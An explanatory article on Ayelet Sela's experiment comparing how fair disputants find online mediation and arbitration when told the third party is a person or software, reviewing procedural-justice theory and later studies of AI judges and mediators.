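# Ayelet Sela's "Can Computers Be Fair?": an experiment on software and human mediators and arbitrators

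## What question was the experiment meant to answer?

In *Can Computers Be Fair?* (2018), published in the *Ohio State Journal on Dispute Resolution*, the legal scholar Ayelet Sela reported an experiment on how people judge an online process for settling disputes. Sela told some participants that their mediator or arbitrator was a person and others that it was software, then compared how fair the process seemed to them. She is an assistant professor of law at Bar Ilan University in Israel and a fellow at Stanford Law School. According to her Stanford profile, her research centers on the design of court procedures and access to justice, especially for people who go to court without a lawyer.

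Sela asked whether disputants' experience depends on the method of resolution, mediation or arbitration, and on what she called perceived agency, meaning whether participants were told that the neutral third party who mediates or decides was a person or software. This question is narrower than the one in the title, since a computer might also be fair in the sense that it treats like cases alike or reaches the right result. The article's abstract acknowledges doubts about whether "machine made justice" can meet proper standards of either procedure or substance.

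Suppose a buyer pays $90 for a used camera listed as working, and the shutter jams on the first day. The buyer wants a full refund, but the seller says the camera was fine when it was packed. In mediation, a neutral third party helps them reach their own agreement, such as a $40 refund with the buyer keeping the camera, but cannot impose one. In arbitration, the neutral third party hears both sides and decides the dispute, so one of them may get nothing.

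Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling such a dispute through an internet platform, with or without a human mediator, arbitrator or judge. The platform usually stores evidence and arguments where the parties and any mediator, arbitrator or judge can see them, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Legal Issues in ODR*, and most forms of ODR build on older forms of mediation and arbitration. ODR may be the only practical way to settle the dispute over the camera. As Sela explained in *e-Nudging Justice* (2019), a later article on online courts, designers first built these systems for online commerce because cost, distance and legal obstacles made resolving such disputes in person unfeasible.

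### What makes a process feel fair

Procedural justice is the fairness of the process for handling a dispute, rather than of the outcome. In this line of research, it means how fair the participants think the process is, which researchers measure by asking them.

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began the modern study of the subject in the 1970s. They distinguished a disputant's process control, which is influence over the evidence and arguments that reach the third party, from decision control, which is the power to determine the result. In their laboratory trials, participants tended to rate an adversarial procedure, in which each side presents its own case, as fairer than one in which the decision-maker runs the investigation. Both winners and losers showed this preference. Control over the process could therefore partly make up for losing control over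 the decision. The camera's buyer keeps both kinds of control in mediation. In arbitration, the buyer loses control of the decision but can still send photographs, tell the story and answer the seller.

Thibaut and Walker argued that people care about process control largely because being able to present their evidence gives them a better chance of a just result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in their 1988 book *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, argued that people also read the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in a group. Their work and the research that followed emphasized voice (the chance to present one's side and have it considered), the decision-maker's neutrality, respectful treatment, and trust in the decision-maker's motives. A 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley clearly supports their view. Students received a work target, and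 some could comment on it only after the experimenter had fixed it, when comments could change nothing. These students still rated the procedure as fairer than did students who had no chance to comment, though not as fair as did those who commented beforehand.

These two accounts lead to different expectations about software. If people want control because it improves their chances, then a program that accepts the same photographs and offers the same choices as a human neutral should seem about as fair, at least to someone who thinks it competent. If they want recognition from somebody whose opinion of them counts, a program has less to give. It can send a courteous message, but a buyer may doubt that there is any respect behind it, or that software "considers" a complaint at all. Neutrality may pull the other way, since a program has no friends among the sellers and no bad days. (It may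 have been built by the company that takes the sellers' fees, which is a different worry.)

People who regard a procedure as fair tend to be more satisfied with it and readier to accept an outcome that goes against them. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia start from earlier findings that people obey the law partly because they see it as procedurally just. *Fair governance with humans and machines* draws on Tyler's work to make a similar point about the perceived legitimacy of government actions. Courts depend on consent much more than a marketplace that holds the buyer's payment does. The marketplace can enforce its ruling on a camera even if the loser thinks it unfair, and mostly risks losing repeat business.

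People can easily feel that a procedure on a screen is fair when it isn't. The legal scholar Rafal Morek, whom Sela quotes in the 2019 article, warned that a well-crafted interface can hide errors or bias in the program. Designers can therefore use results on perceived fairness to judge whether people are likely to accept a system, but not whether people should accept it.

### How software entered the process

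The field's best-known image of the software's role comes from Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin's 2001 book *Online Dispute Resolution*. A mediated dispute has two disputants and a third party. Online, they argued, the platform becomes a "fourth party", because its appearance, arrangement and functions shape what can happen and what is likely to happen. If the form on which the camera's buyer complains offers only "item not received" and "item not as described", with no box for free text, a seller who blames the courier cannot say so there. The form's designer has taken some process control from both of them before any neutral reads the file. David Larson, another scholar of the field, asked who chose the options on the screen, what lay behind the default, and whether the program steers people toward a settlement they may not want.

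Sela's 2019 article sorts ODR processes by how much the fourth party does, which can be a little or nearly everything. Transposed processes only move the conversation from a room to an online channel, as when a human mediator talks to the buyer and seller by text message or video. Restructured processes use forms and questionnaires to simplify how the parties provide and exchange information. In automated processes, algorithms assist the disputants and the third party or take over some of the third party's work. *The Effect of Online Technologies on Dispute Resolution System Design* (2017) had a wider version of the last category, which Sela called novelty. It also included models such as crowdsourced juries, which she later left out because courts had no use for them.

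eBay was the leading commercial example of online dispute resolution (ODR). It faced more than sixty million disputes a year, most of them over small sums and between people far apart. Its Resolution Center led buyers and sellers through a series of steps and resolved about 90 percent of disputes without involving an eBay employee. That figure comes from a book by Colin Rule and Amy Schmitz. Rule ran the system as director of ODR for eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts* (2019). There is no particular reason to doubt the figure, but it measures how many disputes the software closed, which could include buyers who gave up as well as buyers who felt properly heard.

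Public courts then took an interest. *The New New Courts*, a 2017 article by Orna Rabinovich-Einy and Ethan Katsh, treats online courts as a second turning point in access to justice, after the spread of mediation and other alternatives to trial. They had argued in *Digital Justice* (2014) that digital technology was producing ever more disputes and straining the older ways of dealing with them. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public body that divides the work between software and people. As Sela described it in 2019, an automated questionnaire called the Solution Explorer helps people diagnose their problem, and the parties can then negotiate in writing on the platform. If that fails, a staff mediator steps in, and a tribunal member decides whatever remains unresolved. By December 2018, people had used the Solution Explorer over 50,000 times, and the tribunal had processed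 nearly 9,000 disputes.

Software guides the user at the tribunal, and people do the mediating and judging. Sela's experiment concerned a further step, in which disputants believe that the mediator or arbitrator is itself software. That step has since become easier to imagine. *Roles AI Is and Should Be Playing in Dispute Resolution* (2026) points to studies that rated language models highly as mediators compared with humans, both for their choice of intervention and for their wording, although other studies found weaker performance.

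Sela wrote in 2019 that only a few empirical studies had looked at how the design of an online dispute resolution system affects the process, and that they mostly measured satisfaction or perceived fairness. In one, an earlier experiment of her own, she compared text with recorded video as the means of communication in an online court process. Others examined how divorcing men and women rated online mediation, or what users thought of a small-claims pilot. The closest evidence on whether it matters if the third party is a human or software came from psychologists who studied how people behave toward computers, and their findings conflicted.

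### Do people treat software as they treat people?

In a 1996 book, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people respond to computers, television and other media socially, much as they respond to one another. They called this idea the Media Equation. The proposed explanation was that people react out of habit to social cues, such as a machine's use of language and turn-taking, without thinking about where the cues come from. To test the idea, researchers took established findings from social psychology and reran the studies with a computer in place of one of the people. In an experiment on politeness, people who rated a computer's performance on that same computer gave kinder answers than people who used a different one, much as people soften criticism to someone's face. Other studies reported similar parallels for teamwork, humor and the disclosure of personal information.

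If this is right, it should matter little whether a mediator is labelled as software or human. A program that greets the camera's buyer, asks what happened and politely sums up the answer gives most of the cues that a human mediator would give through the same chat window.

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, tested the idea more strictly. They asked 130 undergraduates to imagine a plane crash in the desert and to rank twelve salvaged items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by their value for survival. Each student then discussed the items one at a time, in writing, with a partner. A phrase in the instructions told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was another student in the next room. In fact, a computer chose every reply from the same stock of scripted comments, according to whether the "partner" had ranked an item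 higher or lower than the student had. The experimenters also varied the tone of the script, making some partners sound commanding and others deferential, and they chose students who had rated themselves as clearly assertive or clearly unassertive.

Students who believed they were writing to a person used about 35 words per comment and spent 89 seconds on each, while those who believed they were writing to a program used 28 words and spent 72 seconds. Two coders who did not know what the students had heard read the transcripts and correctly identified 79 percent of the time which kind of partner a student had in mind. The widest gap was in remarks that served the relationship more than the task: compliments, advice, questions, concessions, and insults. Students made an average of 11.9 such remarks to a supposed person and 2.8 to a supposed program.

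Students judged the supposed person and the supposed program equally expert at the task, so a low opinion of the computer's competence does not explain the gap. Hostility was concentrated in exchanges between assertive students and a domineering partner they believed was human. These exchanges turned into power struggles, with nearly three hostile remarks on average. Equally assertive students stayed calm when they believed the same lines came from a program. Shechtman and Horowitz concluded that a machine may sometimes be better suited to encounters where contact with another person would bring out anger or embarrassment.

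That evidence suggests two opposing effects on the camera buyer. A buyer who believes that software is reading the complaint may write a shorter, flatter one and so make less use of the voice that the process offers. The same buyer may also take a firm question as routine rather than as an accusation. That experiment can't show which effect would be stronger, because the students' partner was a peer giving an opinion about flashlights, not a neutral third party with influence over anybody's money, and the students didn't rate fairness.

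Research on mediation itself had also looked at electronic mediators. In 2004 Daniel Druckman and colleagues reported three experiments on a web-based tool that diagnosed whether a negotiation was moving toward agreement, identified likely sources of trouble and gave advice drawn from empirical research. Role-players used it while trying to settle seven issues in a simulated conflict resembling the one between the United States and Iraq before the war. This was much closer to a mediator's work than a chat about desert survival, but the experiments tested how the tool affected negotiating behavior. It is hard to draw conclusions about perceived agency from such a test, because replacing a human mediator with a program can change the advice, its timing and its wording as well as the disputants' belief about where it comes from. Unless the experimenter holds the rest constant, any of these changes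 could explain a difference in the ratings.

That is why the experiment varies what participants are told about the third party, as Shechtman and Horowitz did with the desert partner. It also includes both mediation and arbitration, a comparison neither earlier study could provide. A mediator works largely through rapport and persuasion, where a human might seem to have the advantage. An arbitrator weighs two accounts and rules on them, and some people may prefer to leave that job to a machine with no stake in the result. If so, labeling the third party as software could count against it in mediation but in its favor in arbitration.

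## How did the experiment work, and what did it find?

Participants in the experiment went through an online process for resolving e-commerce disputes. Sela varied both the method (mediation or arbitration) and whether the third party was described as a person or as software, which gave four versions of the process.

A program seems to have run the process in every version of the experiment, whatever participants heard about it. The article's abstract calls the processes "human-powered" and "automated (software-powered)", but in 2019 Sela described the difference as one in the "perceived agency of the ODR program". If a program did run every version, the experiment could not show whether software mediates or arbitrates better than a person does. The original version of Sela's article dates from December 2016, about six years before the release of ChatGPT, so participants who heard that their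 mediator was software probably pictured something closer to eBay's guided forms than to a chatbot that could discuss their dispute with them.

### Measuring how fair the process felt

Sela's article proposes an instrument for measuring disputants' experience of procedural justice in ODR. Online courts' surveys show why one is useful. The courts service for England and Wales reported in 2019 that nine out of ten users of its online money claims service were satisfied or very satisfied. Sela objected that the figure was hard to interpret because the service had not published its questions. A buyer who gets $90 back within two days may be very satisfied without feeling that anyone considered the photographs.

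British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal asked its users about fairness, professionalism, ease of use and timeliness, among other things. The answers were fairly positive overall, but nearly a third of respondents said the process was not easy to understand or use, a complaint that a single satisfaction score could have hidden.

Sela had already used procedural justice as the outcome in her experiment on text and video. In *Streamlining Justice* (2016), she proposed an online court for people without lawyers, mainly for their cases against government agencies, and tested different ways for the litigant and the judge to communicate. They exchanged text or recorded video messages and, as with email, did not have to be online at the same time.

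The judge's medium consistently affected how litigants experienced the process, whether the litigants used text or video. Litigants had the best experience when the judge sent video and they wrote text. This arrangement did better than text in both directions, which was the usual design, and better than video in both directions, which theorists had favored but which required litigants to record themselves.

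This result is some reason to expect that it matters online whether the third party seems human, since video, unlike text, shows a face. But video also carries tone of voice and may make a message easier to follow, so the benefit may not come from seeing a person.

### Whether the label mattered more in one method

A design with four versions can show whether people find mediation fairer than arbitration, whether they find a mediator or arbitrator fairer when it is labeled a person rather than software, and whether the effect of that label depends on the method. Statisticians call this last effect an interaction. The following fairness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are invented to illustrate one.

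| Invented ratings | Told the third party is a person | Told the third party is software |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mediation | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Arbitration | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The software label lowers the rating by a full point in mediation and raises it by a full point in arbitration. These effects cancel out when the two methods are averaged, so the person and the software each score 4.75. An experiment on mediation alone would have suggested that people distrust software, and one on arbitration alone that they prefer it. The result would also be an interaction if software had scored higher in mediation and lower in arbitration, or if the person had scored higher in both methods but by much more in one of them.

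Sela's results appear to include an interaction of some kind, but the evidence for this is indirect. Neither the article's abstract nor Sela's 2019 summary states a result. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (2026), Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review research on attitudes to AI in law and conclude that people's preferences depend heavily on context. They list control over the outcome and the authority to decide among the factors that matter, with mediation versus arbitration as an example, and cite Sela's experiment for this point.

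Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy also cite two other works alongside Sela's. One is a paper by Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett on whether robot judges would change litigation and settlement. The other is a survey in which dispute resolution professionals welcomed online platforms for communicating with courts but weakly opposed using AI to assist with case handling and decisions. Sela's is the only title of the three that names both mediation and arbitration, so the example probably comes from her experiment. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy do not say in which method the software did better, or how large the difference was. Their citation therefore supports the view that the method affects how people judge software, but it doesn't show whether Sela's participants preferred a human mediator or a software arbitrator.

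## What did Sela conclude, and how well does the study support it?

Sela's participants seem to have accepted software as a mediator but not as an arbitrator. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) reports that people had a positive perception of procedural justice when software was the mediator and a negative one when it was the arbitrator. This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented table above, and of the guess that people want a human for rapport and a machine for impartial rulings. "Positive" could mean that software scored higher than a person, or only that its ratings were good in themselves. It probably means that software scored higher, because Yalcin and colleagues mention the result while comparing attitudes to human and algorithmic decision-makers.

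Decision control is a plausible explanation, since the camera's buyer can reject a software mediator's suggestion but not a software arbitrator's ruling. Participants may also have doubted whether software could choose between two conflicting stories, which a mediator doesn't have to do. The remedies differ, because a right of appeal would help with a lack of control, while doubts about competence call for evidence that the program rules well.

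### What follows for designers and regulators

Sela ended the article by discussing what the findings meant for the design, regulation and practice of ODR, and called for an updated research agenda. The result, as Yalcin and colleagues describe it, supports designers using software first as a mediator and leaving binding decisions to a person. A marketplace that wanted software to rule on small claims could let the loser ask for a human arbitrator, but none of the experiment's four versions combined the two.

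The case for regulation depends on the effect of the label. If a few words about who is deciding can change how fair a process seems, a company has a reason to choose words that make its process seem fairer. It could give its program a first name and a photograph, or give the title of arbitrator to an employee who approves the program's rulings without reading them. A rule requiring platforms to say truthfully who or what decides would therefore make sense, though an honest label might make people less willing to accept a software arbitrator's rulings even when the rulings are good.

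A company with a popular software mediator can't assume that its customers will accept the same program as an arbitrator. It would have to ask them again, about fairness as well as satisfaction.

Sela gave more detailed advice in the 2019 article on online courts. She argued that designers of these courts should test their choices instead of relying on trial and error, and should meet higher ethical standards than designers of shopping sites, who usually want to push users toward a particular click. She also wanted researchers to record what people do as well as how they feel. They could track how much relevant information litigants provide, which options they use or give up, how many procedural errors they make and how often they abandon a case. Fairness ratings alone would not show that a buyer lost by writing only two lines to a program if the buyer never suspected that a fuller account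 would have won.

### From a label to working software

Changing only the label isolates the effect of participants' beliefs about the third party, but it leaves out differences in how real software and people behave. For example, a program might misread the photograph of the jammed shutter or suggest the same $40 to everyone, and a human arbitrator might be curt or late.

*Evaluating an Automated Mediator for Joint Narratives in a Conflict Situation* (2019) reports nearly the reverse experiment, in which participants worked with either a human or an automated mediator. A statistical test of equivalence showed that they rated the two as equally fair, but they trusted the human more. Participants mostly thought the mediator was a person even when it was software. The equal ratings therefore suggest that a program can behave in a way that seems fair, but they don't show that people would still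 find it fair if they knew it was a program. Sela's experiment addresses whether they would.

The setting also limits the result. Someone who loses a made-up case over a camera loses no money, and may be curious about a software arbitrator where a real buyer would be angry. Even with real money at stake, many people would put speed first in a dispute over a small purchase. A parent who would happily use a software mediator to get $90 back might well object to one in a custody case. People who are comfortable with technology may also judge software differently from those who struggle with online forms. In 2019, Sela recommended that studies of online courts compare people by age, gender, education, literacy and digital literacy.

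The outcome of a decision can affect fairness ratings more than whether the decision-maker is labeled human or software. In an experiment reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, participants received a favorable or unfavorable decision from either a human resources manager or an AI system. An unfavorable decision lowered the manager's fairness rating by 2.35 points and the AI system's by about 1.5. The AI system's rating was about half a point higher than the manager's after unfavorable decisions, but the two did not differ significantly after favorable ones.

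If arbitration, where one side may get nothing, disappointed more people than mediation did, that alone could make it seem less fair. Disappointment less easily explains a dislike of software arbitrators in particular. If disputants react as the participants in *For Me or Against Me?* did, losing should have made software look better than a person, whereas Yalcin and colleagues report the opposite. The comparison is loose, since a personnel decision has no opposing party, but it makes the reported result a little more credible.

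Sela accepted in 2019 that online experiments, like laboratory ones, may be unrealistic and that their results may not hold elsewhere. One remedy was to run them on an exact or near-exact copy of a working online court. She thought randomized controlled trials in live systems were arguably better. A court would randomly assign real litigants to one of two versions of its website and compare their behavior and questionnaire answers. Commercial sites already run similar tests to find which version of a page brings more sign-ups.

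Such trials treat litigants unequally, which is awkward for a court. Sela cited a research ethics standard under which random assignment is acceptable if experts as a group don't know which version is better. She added that the risks should be minimal and that litigants should be the ones who stand to benefit.

Her proposal works well for the layout of a form but less well for the label on a third party. A court can't tell half its litigants that a person is deciding when software is, and Sela herself expected courts to be transparent about their design. An honest trial would have to send some cases to software and others to people, and label both truthfully. It would then test the whole service, including its speed and mistakes, so it couldn't isolate the effect of the label. Researchers probably need both kinds of study, since a field trial would show whether people accept a software arbitrator,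 and a label experiment could help explain why they don't.

### Feeling fair and being fair

Even a perfect field trial would leave open whether a process that feels fair is fair, and a company that optimizes its fairness ratings may get better at hiding any unfairness.

Sela's 2019 article gives several reasons to take this seriously. People judge whether a website is trustworthy in a fraction of a second, largely from its colors and visual complexity, which have nothing to do with the quality of a ruling. In a 2018 survey by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, 81 percent of respondents said they had been treated fairly, yet nearly a quarter felt that the tribunal had not given them information that prepared them for the process. Sela also noticed that the tribunal's questionnaire shows types of legal problem as a grid of tiles. Someone whose client hasn't paid for a service might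 click on "loans and debts", near the center, when the right tile is the one for buying and selling goods and services. That person would have chosen the wrong type of problem but would have no reason to feel unfairly treated.

Defenders of this research reply that perceived fairness has practical effects of its own. For example, according to findings Sela cited, it affects how committed people remain to the outcome in the long term. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy also treat perceptions as something to study alongside AI's objective performance.

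That is a good reply as long as someone does measure performance. A researcher could give a software arbitrator cases with known facts, swap the buyer's and seller's names, and see whether its rulings change. Disputants' answers to a questionnaire about respect and voice would not reveal such bias, because each disputant sees only one case.

### Sternlight's case for human neutrals

The legal scholar Jean Sternlight doubts that computers suit most disputes. Shack (2019), in *The Psychological Complications of Resolving Disputes Online*, summarizes her argument, which starts with how people perceive and remember a conflict. Each side tends to believe that its own version is the only possible one. Mediators and lawyers try to weaken that belief, and research suggests that reading a message on a screen is not enough to do so. People also often don't know what they want, or want several things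 that change over time. For example, a seller who says the case is about $90 may really care about a bad review.

Sternlight adds that check boxes and short text fields keep disputants from explaining their concerns or learning about the other side's, and make it hard to build trust. She also thinks a trusted person is more likely than a computer to talk someone out of an unreasonable position, even if both convey the same information.

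This last claim is close to what Sela tested, because it holds the message constant and changes who delivers it. If participants found a software mediator fair, they at least weren't put off by knowing that no person was there. But fairness ratings don't show whether anybody gave up an unreasonable position. Sternlight also accepts that ODR may suit disputes where people want simple, predictable things, such as those over small online purchases. Sela's experiment used an e-commerce dispute, so its result is compatible with most of Sternlight's argument.

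The strongest answer to Sternlight is that language models can ask open questions and respond to what a person wrote. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe a 2024 comparison in which evaluators who were not expert mediators rated a model's messages as at least as good as those of human mediators in 84 percent of cases, on criteria that included neutrality and awareness of emotion. In another 2024 study, AI-written statements of common ground brought people with opposing views on divisive issues closer together. This weakens Sternlight's objections to check boxes and her doubt that text on a screen can shift entrenched views. It is a weaker answer to her point about trust, since a well-worded message may still have less effect when the reader knows that no person wrote it.

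### Reception and later use

The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution gave Sela's article its 2018 award for an outstanding professional article. The prize is for work that advances understanding of alternatives to trial, according to Bar Ilan University's *Awards from International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution*. The award is good evidence that specialists valued the article, but not that its result would hold in a working court.

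Later scholars have used the article in different ways. Yalcin and colleagues treat it as evidence about attitudes to algorithms in their paper on how people see algorithmic judges. *The Vanishing Third Party* (2025), a University of Haifa article on the automation of dispute resolution, cites page 93, the third of the article's 58 pages, probably for background rather than for the experiment. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021), a machine-learning paper, lists it but gives the date as January 2012.

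The wrong date is harmless, but other citations could mislead readers about the experiment. Yalcin and colleagues write that software was "used as" mediator or arbitrator, which suggests that Sela compared a program's work with a person's. But by her own account, she varied what participants were told. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite the article again beside a finding that people trust a human or AI judge more if the judge seems empathetic. Sela's experiment involved mediators and arbitrators, so it offers at most indirect support for a claim about judges.

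Sela has since turned from how individual disputants experience a process to how technology helps large numbers of people bring claims. In mass arbitration, lawyers file many individual claims against the same company, often because its contracts rule out class actions. In *Technologies of Mass Arbitration* (October 2025), Sela argues that technology made this possible. Plaintiffs' lawyers use digital and AI tools to find clients, check their claims and generate documents, while arbitration providers have added structured online filing, tools for appointing arbitrators, and virtual hearings.

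Sela presents mass arbitration as an example of how legal technology can narrow the gap in access to justice, and suggests that courts could borrow from it for debt collection and landlord-tenant disputes. Most of the technology she describes prepares and manages claims rather than deciding them, so her optimism about it is consistent with participants' reported dislike of software arbitrators. She also calls arbitration providers "innovation labs" that can test new procedures faster than courts, partly because they respond to the market. Those commercial incentives are also a reason to have the results checked independently, since a provider may learn what keeps its customers happy without learning whether its rulings are right.

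## Do later experiments on AI judges, mediators and arbitrators agree?

Later experiments mostly agree with the result that Yalcin and colleagues attribute to Sela's study. People tend to rate software as less fair than a person when it decides a case, and they seem more open to it when it only helps the parties settle. Unlike Sela's experiment, though, these don't test both mediation and arbitration with both human and software labels, so comparing the two methods means comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

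### Software that decides

*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of how the label alone affects ratings. In the experiment, 264 people online rated a legal decision attributed to a human judge, an AI judge or the two together. Participants rated decisions attributed to AI significantly lower on procedural fairness, and also lower on interactional fairness, which concerns how respectfully and openly a decision-maker treats people. Decisions attributed to a human and an AI together scored about the same as those attributed to a human alone.

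Changing the label doesn't change how polite a decision is, so the lower interactional rating suggests that people doubt whether software can show respect at all, as Lind and Tyler's account would predict. The study is small, with fewer than 90 people per version if the groups were equal, and small studies that find an effect often overstate its size.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two much larger experiments, with 7,651 participants in all. Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. According to Hermstrüwer's (2026) seminar abstract for the same project, the researchers also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly.

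Participants rated the algorithm as less fair than the human, a difference researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. Giving a human the final say eliminated the gap, even when that person barely looked at the case. So if an arbitrator glanced at a program's ruling on the camera and approved it, people might well find the process as fair as one in which the arbitrator did all the work.

The buyer has no more control over the decision in that version than with software alone, so a lack of decision control can't fully explain the dislike of software arbitrators. Participants may have assumed that even a hurried person would catch an absurd ruling, or they may have wanted someone to be accountable for the ruling.

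Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A human reviewer may mainly reassure people who already trust human officials. The study also warns of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. An employee who approves a program's rulings without reading them raises the same concern, and the experiment provides evidence that such approval could have this effect.

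### Software that mediates

The best recent evidence on mediation is an online experiment with 1,000 participants by Hai Jin Park, a law professor at Hanyang University in Seoul. *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025) studied court-annexed mediation, which takes place alongside a court case. Park distinguished between using a chatbot to run the mediation and using AI to draft the settlement proposal.

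Participants were skeptical of AI mediation at first, but much less so after going through the process and seeing the proposal. They often judged AI-drafted proposals fairer and more accurate than human-drafted ones. However, neither the chatbot nor the AI draft significantly changed their willingness to accept the proposal or their satisfaction with the mediation.

In another summary of the study, Park reported that perceptions of fairness and accuracy fully accounted for the AI draft's effect on acceptance and satisfaction. The two summaries are compatible if the draft's perceived quality made people more willing to accept it while some remaining reluctance about AI made them less willing. Mediators can't rely on a fairer-seeming proposal to produce more settlements.

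Park also found that explaining the general rules behind a proposal increased acceptance when a chatbot ran the mediation. An explanation specific to the case reduced acceptance when a human had written the proposal, perhaps because it gave people more to argue with.

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* reports a less encouraging result from an experiment on online arguments. Participants saw heated conversations, each followed by a message from a facilitator, who tries to redirect an argument much as a mediator might. The message was labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, but the wording was identical. Participants rated the AI lower on both warmth and competence, whereas machines are commonly seen as cold but capable. Those who had already been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it.

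A facilitator has no power to decide, so this result goes against the idea that people accept software whenever they keep control. But it is consistent with Park's finding that resistance fades with experience.

Other researchers have tested what AI mediators do rather than how people react to the AI label. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), the comparison of mediators' messages that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe, raters also judged the type of intervention. They rated the language models' choice at least as good as the human one in 62 percent of cases, a weaker result than for the wording of the messages. The raters judged written disputes in which no disputant could reply.

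Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested such a mediator in a live dispute much like the one over the camera. A buyer wants a refund for a basketball jersey, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. All 164 participants played the seller, and a language model played the buyer. Each participant had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were novices from a crowdsourcing site, and participants learned which parties were AI only after the dispute.

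Sellers' negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator's messages but did not fall significantly after a human mediator's. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human raters' only moderately for anger and hardly at all for fear. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in exchange for removing a review, at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, so that a trade could help both, sellers did better with the AI mediator than with a human one.

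Even so, the AI mediator did not clearly produce more agreements. Talks failed in 47 percent of disputes with an AI mediator, 58 percent with a human mediator and 54 percent with none. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Hale and Gratch reported no fairness ratings, so their experiment adds to Sela's but does not test its findings. It shows that a program can now do a fair amount of a mediator's work, at least compared with an untrained person.

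### Earlier evidence on the fairness gap

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen and colleagues reported two experiments in which participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. According to the technology news site Innovation Origins, human judges scored an average of 4.4 for procedural fairness on a 7-point scale, and AI judges slightly below 4. The difference is modest, and both scores are near the middle of the scale.

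The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could understand its decisions. An AI judge that offered both seemed as fair as a human judge who offered neither. This comparison favors the AI judge, because a human judge can also hold hearings and explain decisions. It is most relevant where the realistic alternative is a rushed official who sends a form letter.

Chen and colleagues also examined why people preferred a human. People's belief that a human would be more accurate and consider the case more thoroughly seemed to matter more than their doubts about voice. This supports Thibaut and Walker's view that people value a procedure largely because they expect it to produce a just result. If so, the gap could shrink as people come to see AI as accurate. The 2026 finding about brief human review complicates this explanation, because such a review adds little thoroughness.

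Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach had already looked at the space between a human and a machine. For *Fair governance with humans and machines*, they asked 1,598 participants about predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. They compared four arrangements:

- a human deciding alone
- a human using an algorithm's assessment as extra information
- a human who mostly followed the algorithm
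- an algorithm deciding alone

Participants rated the procedures without knowing the outcome of any particular case, so they couldn't simply be approving of a result they liked. They rated a closely involved human with an algorithm's help as fairest, and the algorithm alone as least fair. They apparently didn't object to the algorithm as such, since adding one to a human's work didn't lower fairness ratings.

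Better reasons can also narrow the fairness gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on refugee transfers, daycare places and university admissions. One group saw only the outcome. A second also saw an empty statement that the decision followed "applicable regulations", and a third saw the outcome with the general rule behind it. The other two groups saw the rule and an explanation of the individual case, which gave either the cause of the decision or what would have changed it.

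The camera's buyer might learn that the refund claim failed because the complaint came after the 30-day deadline, or that a complaint within 30 days would have succeeded. Individual explanations like these made both human and automated decisions seem fairer. They helped automated decisions more, and in some cases made them seem about as fair as human ones. A platform can easily cite the regulations, but to explain an individual decision, its system has to connect the facts with the rule.

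### Why the results differ

Most of the studies that find a clear gap asked people to judge somebody else's case. The gap looks weaker in studies where participants had something at stake. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied 329 participants who were receiving topics for a university course. The allocation process was the same for everyone, but some were told that a lecturer had chosen their topic and others that an AI had. How participants saw the allocation depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who had supposedly chosen it.

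This result doesn't prove that the label has no effect. If the true gap were 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, about what Chen and colleagues found, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5, a study with 329 participants in two equal groups would fail to detect it about a third of the time. The study also differs from a dispute because a student who gets an unwanted topic has no opponent who gained what the student lost.

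*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) studied punishment in a laboratory game played for money. Players could contribute points to a shared project. Those who kept some back lost points as a penalty, and each chose whether a computer or another participant would impose it. In one version, the computer picked at random between two penalties, while the human could choose. Players generally rated human and computer punishments as equally fair, but they rated a human more highly for choosing the milder penalty.

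People seem to give credit for mercy only when whoever showed it could have chosen not to. A software arbitrator that awards the camera's buyer a partial refund as a goodwill gesture might therefore get less credit than a person who does the same. The players who gave these ratings had also chosen their punisher, which probably led them to rate both kinds of punisher higher than if the experimenters had assigned one.

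The type of dispute also matters. Eiichiro Watamura asked people in Japan about AI adjudicators in two studies, with 1,384 and 596 participants. The first study used 46 short descriptions of legal disputes, and participants answered differently for conflicts about personal relationships than for institutional or procedural ones. They strongly preferred a human for the relationship disputes.

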